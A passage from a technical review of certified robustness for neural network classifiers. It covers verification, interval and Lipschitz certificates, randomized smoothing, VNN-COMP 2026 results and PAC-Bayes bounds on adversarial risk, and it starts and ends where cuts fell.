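Both methods are exact, or "complete", meaning that given enough time they produce either a proof of robustness or a perturbation that changes the prediction. But $k$ undecided neurons have up to $2^k$ combinations of states. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. By 2019, exact methods had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and even those networks had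 to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

### Interval propagation and other relaxations

A relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one that allows every output the network can produce, along with some it cannot. If the lead stays positive for all of these outputs, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the input may still be robust.

The cheapest relaxation is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

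$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2+0.1.$$

At the input $(1,\,0.2)$ the neurons output 1.2 and 0.8, and the lead is 0.5. Now let the adversary change each input by up to 0.2:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $x_2$ | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| $s$ | −0.3 | 1.3 |

Interval propagation gives no certificate because its lower bound on the lead is $0.8-1.2+0.1=-0.3$. But the input is robust, because both neurons stay on throughout and so $s=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)+0.1=2x_2+0.1$, which never falls below 0.1. The interval bound is too low because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.8$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=1.2$. For this input, interval propagation certifies radii below 0.125, whereas the true limit is 0.25.

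Linear bound propagation avoids this error by carrying formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead of numbers, so that $x_1$ cancels. It still loses precision at neurons that may be on or off. One common relaxation lets $d$ in the integer program take any value between 0 and 1. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1, this permits an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the real output is 0.

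The leading verifiers combine the two approaches by branch and bound. They first try a relaxation. If it fails, they pick an undecided neuron, treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, and bound the lead in each. Every split tightens the relaxation, and enough splits make it exact, but the number of cases can double with each neuron split.

How well this works depends on how the network was trained. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran such a verifier on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. The network withstood AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, on 73.26% of test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. This comparison alone does not show whether the attacks missed many harmful perturbations or the network was robust in a way the verifier could not prove in the time allowed.

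Certified training makes proofs easier by putting the relaxation into the training loss, so the network learns weights that give a high computed lower limit on the lead. The loosest relaxation, interval propagation, has worked better for this than tighter ones because it produces a smoother loss. Recent methods combine it with ordinary attacks. A network that De Palma trained in this way, with the adversarially trained network as its teacher, withstood AutoAttack on 70.71% of images, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 81.55% instead of 88.23%. At a radius of 8/255 the loss of accuracy was much larger, with 55.13% instead of 78.16%.

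### Lipschitz certificates

A different approach limits how fast the scores can change anywhere. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $t$ never moves the vector of scores by more than $Lt$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the difference between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,Lt$, so no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{s(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can reduce the lead to zero. The certificate costs a single run of the network, since the lead is available as soon as the scores are.

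The hard part is finding a small $L$ that is provably correct. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers always gives a valid $L$, but often one that is far too large. In the two-neuron network the lead is a single number, so the radius is the lead divided by the lead's own constant. In the maximum norm, each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, although the true constant is 2. The resulting radius is $0.5/4=0.125$, no better than interval propagation. In the $\ell_2$ norm, each layer has constant $\sqrt2$, and the product, 2, equals the true constant because the first layer's weight matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally.

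This is why most designs force the weight matrices to be orthogonal or nearly so. Doing this took a lot of computation, and most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the matrices while keeping them orthogonal, and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which preserve distances exactly. Its networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, have one to two billion parameters. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models.

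Transformers' attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Modified versions have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network altogether. They start from any base classifier $h$ and build a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $h$ most often outputs when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

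$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[h(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

Suppose $h$ returns class $c$ with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under this noise. Then $g$ returns $c$ for every perturbation of $x$ whose $\ell_2$ norm is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and the radius is about 0.64. If one also has an upper limit $q$ on the probability of every other class, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q))$, which is larger when the remaining probability is spread over several classes.

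A fixed perturbation $\epsilon$ moves the centre of the Gaussian that the noisy inputs follow from $x$ to $x+\epsilon$. All we know about $h$ is that it returns $c$ on a region with probability at least $p$ under the original Gaussian. To prove that the radius holds, we need to find the smallest probability that region can have under the shifted Gaussian.

Let $t$ be the distance of a noisy input from $x$, measured along the direction of $\epsilon$. The ratio of the shifted density to the original density depends only on $t$ and grows with it. The worst possible region therefore collects its probability $p$ where the ratio is smallest, which means all points with $t\le\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, and it shows that the worst base classifier is a linear one with its boundary at right angles to $\epsilon$. After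 the shift, $t$ has mean $\|\epsilon\|$ instead of 0, so the region's probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\epsilon\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This lower bound on the probability of $c$ exceeds one half exactly when $\|\epsilon\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and $c$ is then still the most frequent class. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the probability of $c$ from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.5.

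The worst-case linear classifier fails just beyond $R$, so $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. had proved earlier guarantees for smoothing, with smaller radii. Later work linked the result to Lipschitz certificates by showing that, for any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the probability of class $c$ under noise has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$.

### Estimating p by sampling

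Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as its guess for $c$. It then draws $N=100{,}000$ fresh copies, so that the same noise doesn't both select the class and measure its frequency. It counts how often $h$ returns $c$ on the fresh copies and computes a lower confidence limit for $p$ from the binomial distribution. If the limit exceeds one half, the procedure returns $c$ and the radius for that limit. Otherwise it abstains.

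With failure probability $\delta=0.001$, the returned radius is wrong in at most one run in a thousand. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive class $c$, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 1,000 copies, 900 of which receive class $c$, the radius is only about 0.55.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if the classifier assigns all $N$ copies to the same class, the lower limit on that class's probability is only $\delta^{1/N}$. This allows a radius of about $3.2\sigma$ for $N=10{,}000$ and about $3.8\sigma$ for $N=100{,}000$, so ten times the computation adds only about $0.6\sigma$.

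On a graphics card of the time, certifying one image took 15 seconds for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Prediction without certification, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. However, an adversary inside the certified radius can make the prediction procedure abstain by bringing the class frequencies close to one half.

A higher noise level $\sigma$ gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also hides the content of the image, which lowers $p$ and accuracy. The base classifier therefore has to work well on very noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Recent methods usually remove the noise first with a diffusion model, which is built to generate images by denoising, and then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this approach as state of the art with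 off-the-shelf parts. For ImageNet, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) used a large denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

Gaussian smoothing works best in the $\ell_2$ norm. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per colour value on a CIFAR-10 image would require a certified $\ell_2$ radius of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. Certificates in the maximum norm therefore come mostly from verifiers, and results in the two norms are not directly comparable.

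### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the method certifies that radius. It is a lower bound on the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Together, the two bounds can narrow the true share to a small range. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's networks had an average certified accuracy of 64.43% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 70.62%. At 8/255 the figures were 35.05% and 36.40%, a gap of only 1.35 percentage points.

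Each randomized smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so the share of test inputs certified as correctly classified is called approximate certified accuracy. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by 255 or a thousand values by 8 each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent values in the maximum norm. The networks have seven layers. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. All figures are percentages.

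| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

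The wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the standard one at 2/255, but the images the verifier left undecided could reverse the order. If all of them were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The certified accuracy here depends as much on the verifier's time limit as on the network.

The competition, held in July 2026, compared 13 tools on 3,373 main-track tasks, including image classification, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that used attacks and relaxations but no branching produced 544 proofs. Comparing that number with the winner's 1,982 somewhat exaggerates the value of branching, because several benchmarks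 had excluded images that a basic relaxation could certify.

A 94% success rate does not mean verifiers can handle most networks in use. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 tasks let the adversary change only one pixel. The vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their tasks use a radius of 1/255.

A verifier's output can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, with one such case for α,β-CROWN and 955 for an early-stage tool with a known bug. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, and this rounding can matter when the lead is close to zero. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

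### One input or all new inputs

If a photograph has a certified radius of 0.64, no smaller perturbation can change the classifier's prediction for it, even one from an attack that nobody has invented yet. But the next photograph may have no certificate. Certified accuracy also describes only the test images, unless a margin such as Hoeffding's extends it to new ones. The 2021 bound does cover unseen inputs, but only for perturbations drawn from the distribution chosen in advance.

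Viallard and colleagues place their work under attack and defence rather than verification. They see verification as scaling poorly and over-approximating, and both problems persist in 2026. Of the 60,000 tasks behind the table above, 2,994 ran out of time, even though the networks were trained to be easy to verify. De Palma's adversarially trained network received almost no certificates. These objections apply less to randomized smoothing, which already worked on ImageNet in 2019 and needs no relaxation of the network.

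They also distinguish their results from smoothing by noting that Cohen and colleagues estimate the smallest perturbation that could fool the model, while the 2021 bounds limit the probability of being fooled. Both methods sample random noise. In smoothing, the noise is part of the classifier. The prediction is an average over many noisy copies of the input, and a small shift of the input in any direction can change that average only slightly. In the 2021 bounds, the noise stands in for the adversary, and the vote still classifies each perturbed input separately.

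## How did later work bound the worst case on unseen inputs?

Later work extends the worst-case guarantee of a single-input certificate to unseen inputs by changing what a PAC-Bayes bound counts as an error.

PAC-Bayes theory can handle the worst case without any new theorem. For a fixed voter, the worst-case loss on an example is either 0 or 1, and the Seeger form accepts any loss in that range. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

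$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r_{\text{rob}}(Q)\,\|\,r_{\text{rob}}(Q)\big)\le K.$$

Here $r_{\text{rob}}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R_{\text{rob}}(h)$ is the average robust risk of a single voter, $\hat r_{\text{rob}}(Q)$ is the same average on the training data, and $K$ is the usual complexity term.

Computing $\hat r_{\text{rob}}(Q)$ exactly is intractable for a neural network. Attacks can underestimate it, which can make the bound invalid, whereas an overestimate only loosens the bound. The common approach is therefore to replace the worst-case loss with a computable loss that is never smaller.

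Bounding the worst-case loss also removes a restriction on the 2021 certificates, which required the perturbation distribution to be fixed before the posterior. A worst-case loss accounts for every perturbation, so its value for a given voter and example does not depend on the posterior. The bound therefore holds even if the adversary knows everything about the final model.

### Counting uncertified inputs as errors

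Mustafa and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks with random weights. For each weight setting $W$ drawn from the posterior, they apply randomized smoothing to the network $h_W$. The smoothed classifier $g_W$ then has a certified $\ell_2$ radius $R_W(x)$ for each input $x$. Their loss for a fixed radius $b$ is

$$\tilde\ell_W(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g_W(x)=y \text{ and } R_W(x)\ge b,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

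The loss counts an input as correct only if the smoothed network classifies it correctly and certifies it at radius $b$. It therefore overstates the error by counting robust inputs without a certificate as incorrect.

Write $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)$ for the largest $r$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|r)\le c$, which is the Seeger bound solved for the true risk. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

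$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\,R_{\text{rob}}(g_W)\le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\tilde\ell_W(x_i,y_i),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

The proof considers two cases for any network and labelled input. If the prediction is correct and certified, no perturbation shorter than $b$ can change it, so the worst-case loss and $\tilde\ell$ are both 0. Otherwise, $\tilde\ell=1$ and the worst-case loss is at most 1. So $\tilde\ell$ is never below the worst-case loss, on training inputs or new ones, and the average robust risk under $D$ is at most the average of $\tilde\ell$ under $D$. The Seeger form bounds the average of $\tilde\ell$ because $\tilde\ell$ gives one number between 0 and 1 for each network and example.

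The theorem also improves on the 2021 bounds by placing the adversary's maximum inside the average over $W$, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary sees which weights have been drawn before choosing a perturbation. Because the proof bounds the average of $\tilde\ell$ itself, it also limits how often a new input will lack a correct, certified prediction, a result the theorem does not state.

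An earlier workshop paper by Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, reverses the two steps. It applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to the worst-case loss and then replaces the empirical term with the larger, computable one. The resulting number is the same, but this order makes clear that any sound verifier could supply the certificates. Mustafa and colleagues chose smoothing because exact verifiers are too slow for large networks. They would also require the unsmoothed networks to be robust already, which is hard to achieve for most networks drawn from a posterior.

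### Estimating the bound

The average over the posterior and the class probabilities under noise must both be estimated by sampling. Mustafa and colleagues draw $J=300$ weight settings from the posterior. For every training image and weight setting, they follow the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, using 100 noisy copies of the image to determine the predicted class and 10,000 fresh noisy copies to compute a lower confidence limit $p$ for its probability. They count an error if the class is wrong, if $p\le\tfrac12$, or if $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)<b$.

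Let $\hat c$ be the share of errors over all $mJ$ pairs of image and network. Each confidence limit may be wrong with probability $\alpha=0.001$, so $\hat c$ could be slightly too low. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent variables strays from its mean, corrects for this by raising $\hat c$ to

$$\hat u=\hat c+\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\delta'')}{mJ}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta'')}{3mJ}.$$

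The 300 networks may also be unusually good draws from the posterior, which requires a second application of $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}$. The computable bound of Theorem 2 is

$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat u,\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{J}\right),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'-\delta''$. The three terms allow for unlucky draws of images, weights and noise. Each is 0.01 in the experiments, so this probability is at least 97%.

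Suppose there are 15,000 images, $\hat c$ is 0.30 and the KL divergence is 100. The correction for wrong confidence limits raises 0.30 to 0.301, the correction for sampled weights raises it to 0.391, and the PAC-Bayes step gives a final bound of 0.451. In this example, using only 300 weight settings adds 0.09 to the bound, while generalizing from the training images to new ones adds 0.06.

The paper gives two versions of this theorem. The one above comes from the appendix, with the proof. The version in the main text omits the first $\alpha$ and divides $\ln(2/\delta')$ by the number of images instead of the number of weight settings. It would give 0.37 in the example, but the proof does not support it, because the same 300 networks are used for every image. Mustafa and colleagues state that their plots follow Theorem 2, so it is unclear which version they computed.

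More weight settings would tighten the bound, but each one requires 10,100 runs of the network per image. Using 300 settings on 15,000 images already requires about 45 billion runs.

### Training and experiments

The training objective is the quadratic bound from Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used. The prior and posterior are Gaussian. For each batch, the algorithm draws one set of weights and attacks the smoothed network with ten steps of projected gradient descent, averaging the output over four noisy copies of each image to find the gradient. Salman and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2019. The algorithm then updates the centre and variances of the posterior using the perturbed images. Training can use attacks because the theorem holds for every posterior and only the final evaluation needs certificates.

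The experiments cover the full ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2 | 13 |
| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
| Parameters | about 4.8 million | about 41 million |
| Images for learning the prior | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Images for the posterior and the bound | 30,000 | 15,000 |

The noise level was $\sigma=0.5$, and the radius of the training attack grew to 1.0 over the first ten epochs. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

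Mustafa and colleagues report the bounds only as curves plotted against the radius. They describe all the bounds on both data sets as non-vacuous and barely above the certified error on held-out images. "Non-vacuous" is a weak standard here, since the Seeger form is always below 1 when the training loss is. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a robust risk of 0.9, so only bounds below that value are informative.

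According to the text, the bounds with noise of 0.25 instead of 0.5 are better at small radii but fail at radii of 0.7 and above. At this noise level, a certificate at radius 0.7 requires $\Phi^{-1}(p)\ge 2.8$, so the network must return the same class on at least 99.7% of noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, no radius above about 0.8 can be certified, even if all copies agree.

These radii are hard to compare with those of Cohen and colleagues because Mustafa and colleagues standardized all images but do not state whether they measured the radius before or after this step. CIFAR-10 colour values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so a radius of 1 after standardization would correspond to about 0.25 before it.

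The gap between the certified training loss and the bound was about the same for the 41-million-parameter network as for the smaller one. Mustafa and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence measures complexity better than the number of parameters does. Attacking the images during training lowered the certified loss without widening the gap much, although they had expected the harder task to generalize worse. Removing the KL penalty from the training objective improved the training error but made the bounds vacuous.

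The method depends heavily on the prior. On MNIST, centring the prior on a network trained on separate images greatly reduced the gap. On CIFAR-10, with a prior that used no data, the posterior did no better than random guessing. Without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), a learned prior's training error was often close to 0% while the posterior's stayed at around 50%, probably because the prior had overfitted. A dropout rate of 0.2 worked best. Training the posterior failed to converge when the prior variance was above 0.015.

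Mustafa and colleagues chose among such settings by comparing the resulting bounds, and the theorem does not correct for that choice. The missing correction hardly affects the result, since a union bound over 50 candidate priors would add only $\ln(50)/15000\approx0.0003$ to the complexity term.

### Why the networks need smoothing

A linear model shows why random weights and robustness conflict. A perturbation of length $b$ can lower the score $y\,w^\top x$ by up to $b\|w\|$. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights leaves the average score unchanged but makes the weight vector longer on average, so the adversary can move the score further. For example, a weight vector for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value. If its length is 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per weight raises its typical length to $\sqrt{1+3072\cdot0.0009}\approx1.94$, and a perturbation of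 the same length can then move the score almost twice as far. Mustafa and colleagues prove, for a hinge-type loss and at least six inputs, that random weights raise the expected worst-case loss in this way. Smoothing limits this effect because its Lipschitz constant, $1/\sigma$, is the same for all weights.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the error of networks trained without smoothing, when attacked with projected gradient descent, was consistently higher than the certified error of the smoothed networks. An attack gives only a lower estimate of the worst-case error and a certificate gives an upper one, so this is strong evidence that the smoothed networks were more robust. It is weaker evidence about random weights, because the paper describes the unsmoothed networks as deterministic. Networks trained without noise received poor certificates when smoothing was added only after training.

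### The claim to be first

Mustafa and colleagues claim the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for neural networks in adversarial settings. The 2021 bounds were also non-vacuous, but they covered votes of decision trees and averaged risks. Earlier worst-case bounds depend on the norms of a network's weights and are vacuous for modern networks. The claim therefore seems correct among bounds computed from training data.

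That claim does not hold for guarantees on new inputs in general. Since 2019, anyone could certify a smoothed network on held-out images and add the margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the measured error rate. With the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images that Mustafa and colleagues used for the posterior and the bound, this margin would be 1.1 points at 97% confidence, and the network would not need random weights. Their method has the advantage of also learning from these images, but how much it learns is unclear because they do not report the KL divergences. If the posterior barely moved from the prior, the certificate is close to a held-out test, as García-Pérez and colleagues argued about earlier certificates.

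The workshop paper lists three limitations: the bounds apply only to networks with random weights, cover only the $\ell_2$ norm, and require a lot of sampling. It suggests extending the method to other norms using the 2020 smoothing results of Yang and colleagues.

### Voting over weights and noise together

Mustafa and colleagues bound the average robust risk of single networks drawn from the posterior. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* instead studies the majority vote. For each input, this classifier samples weights and input noise together and returns the most frequent class. The weight noise and input noise are both Gaussian, with the same variance for convenience.

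The bound uses a margin $\gamma$. On the training data, a draw counts for the correct class only if that class leads by more than $\gamma$, while wrong classes get a head start of $\gamma$. Let $\hat L_\gamma$ be the vote's error rate under this stricter count. The paper assumes two classes and requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output of the network by more than $\gamma/8$ on any input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote's ordinary risk is then at most

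$$\hat L_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

The margin replaces the factor of two between the Gibbs risk and the vote's risk, but the constants are large. For Dziugaite and Roy's best network, with a KL divergence of 5,144 and 55,000 training images, the square-root term alone would be about 1.2, whereas they obtained a bound of 0.161 using the Seeger form.

The next theorem uses the largest noise variance $\Psi$ that meets the $\gamma/8$ condition for a fully connected ReLU network and inputs of limited length. A layer's spectral norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the product of these norms is large, small changes in the weights or the input can change the output a lot, so $\Psi$ must be small. The KL divergence is roughly the squared length of the weights divided by $\Psi$, so large spectral norms loosen the bound.

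The same variance determines how far an adversary may move an input. If the most frequent class has probability at least $p$ and every other class at most $q$, the certified radius is

$$\sqrt{-2\Psi\,\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2\big)}.$$

For $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, this is about 1.01 standard deviations of the noise, while Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.28. Their argument also works for a base classifier with random weights.

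The paper then states that the bound holds for every perturbation inside the certified radius. This radius differs from input to input, and by definition no perturbation within it can change the vote. The worst-case error within these radii therefore equals the ordinary error, which is why the ordinary and robust theorems have the same right-hand side. A correctly classified input counts as robust even if its radius is nearly zero. A bound on robust risk at a fixed radius would also need to limit how often new inputs have smaller radii, as the loss $\tilde\ell$ does.

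The theorem also leaves a constant factor unspecified, and the paper computes no value of the bound. It uses the theory mainly to justify a training penalty. Other things being equal, smaller spectral norms should both tighten the bound and enlarge the radius. These norms take a lot of computation for large matrices, so the method instead penalizes correlations between the outputs of a linear version of the network under Gaussian noise. The penalty increased training time by 0.5% to 3.3%. Certified test accuracy improved on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, and the certified radius increased modestly, but these experiments did not test the bound.

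*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) derives a PAC-Bayes bound on a smoothed classifier's error on its worst class, because a classifier with low average error can still fail often on one class.

### Linear regression, where the worst case has a formula

For some models the worst-case loss is easy to compute exactly, so no substitute is needed. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, study models that predict a number $y$ by $\theta^\top x$. A perturbation $\epsilon$ changes the prediction by $\theta^\top\epsilon$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this change is at most $b\|\theta\|$ in size when $\|\epsilon\|\le b$, and it reaches that size when $\epsilon$ is parallel to $\theta$. The adversary picks the direction that increases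 the existing error, so

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le b}\big(y-\theta^\top(x+\epsilon)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+b\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

For $\theta=(3,4)$, whose length is 5, a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5 to every error. A prediction that was off by 1 is then off by 1.5, so its squared error rises from 1 to 2.25.

Sabanayagam and colleagues assume Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels and use the negative log-likelihood as the loss, which is a constant plus the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Their robust posterior gives each $\theta$ a weight proportional to its prior weight times $e^{-\ell(\theta)}$, where $\ell(\theta)$ is the total worst-case loss on the training data. The standard Bayes posterior has the same form but uses the ordinary loss instead of the worst-case loss.

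They compared the two posteriors on seven public regression data sets, with a radius of 0.1 for both training and testing. The table gives the average test loss, and lower is better.

| Data set | Bayes, ordinary loss | Robust, ordinary loss | Bayes, worst-case loss | Robust, worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.1586 | 1.1729 | 1.2539 | 1.2178 |
| Air Foil | 1.1656 | 1.1690 | 1.2194 | 1.2175 |
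| Air Quality | 0.9665 | 0.9670 | 0.9826 | 0.9792 |
| Auto MPG | 1.0231 | 1.0228 | 1.0552 | 1.0469 |
| California Housing | 1.1193 | 1.1267 | 1.1910 | 1.1769 |
| Energy Efficiency | 0.9709 | 0.9731 | 0.9996 | 0.9945 |
| Wine Quality | 1.2339 | 1.2322 | 1.2696 | 1.2627 |

The robust posterior has the lower worst-case loss on all seven data sets, and its ordinary loss is slightly higher on five. The gains are small, and they clearly exceed the variation between the five random seeds only on Abalone and California Housing. On Air Foil, the gain is 0.0019 with a standard deviation of 0.008.

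The generalization bound requires a different PAC-Bayes theorem because the squared error has no upper limit. Sabanayagam and colleagues use one that Banerjee and Montúfar published in 2021. It adds a term for how widely the loss can vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}R(\theta)\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}+\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}.$$

Here $R$ and $\hat R$ are the average worst-case losses on new data and on the training data. For $k$ input features with mean squared length $\sigma_x^2$ and a prior variance of $\sigma_p^2$,

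$$c=\frac{2\sigma_p^2(\sigma_x^2+b^2)}{\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=2\left(c(k-1)+1+\frac{\sigma_x^2\|\theta^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The last term of the bound does not shrink as $m$ grows. It also contains $\theta^*$, the true weights behind the data, which are unknown in practice, and it assumes that the labels follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore checked the bounds on synthetic data, with $k=5$, $\sigma^2=1/9$, $\|\theta^*\|^2=0.5$ and $\sigma_p^2=0.01$. With these values and with $\sigma_x^2=1$ and $b=0.1$, the last term is about 7.6 for any $m$, while the true weights have an expected worst-case loss of about 0.5.

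For the standard posterior, the bound on worst-case loss has an additional term, $k b^2\sigma_p^2/(\sigma^2-2mb^2\sigma_p^2)$. This term increases with the number of examples and, for the same values, becomes infinite at about 556 examples. The bound for the robust posterior does not have this term if the radius is the same in training and testing.

Sabanayagam and colleagues' claim to have the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness is too broad, given the 2021 bounds and those of Mustafa and colleagues. Their narrower claim, to have the first such certificates for an adversarial version of Bayesian linear regression, is more plausible.

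### Other guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Most other recent results on the worst case either state theorems without computing a bound for a trained model or use held-out data. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) is in the first group and gives a norm-based bound for networks that classify graphs. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) does not use PAC-Bayes theory. Its method trains a model against a set of data distributions near the training data. If that set contains the true distribution, which is likely with enough data, the training loss bounds the worst-case loss on new inputs. The probability that this guarantee fails decreases exponentially with the number of examples.

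*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) combines certificates for single examples with Hoeffding's inequality on a held-out set. But its perturbations are random, so the result resembles a bound on averaged risk.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, cover the worst case with much less computation per input. They replace the smoothing certificate with a simpler test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and use unlabelled held-out images to set the threshold. The guarantee limits the probability that an adversary changes the prediction for a future input and the test still approves that input.

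The threshold has to allow for perturbations that the held-out images do not contain. Suppose the permitted rate of false approvals is 5%, the noise level is 0.5 and the radius is 0.14. One version of the method sets the threshold so that the rate on noisy copies of unperturbed images is at most

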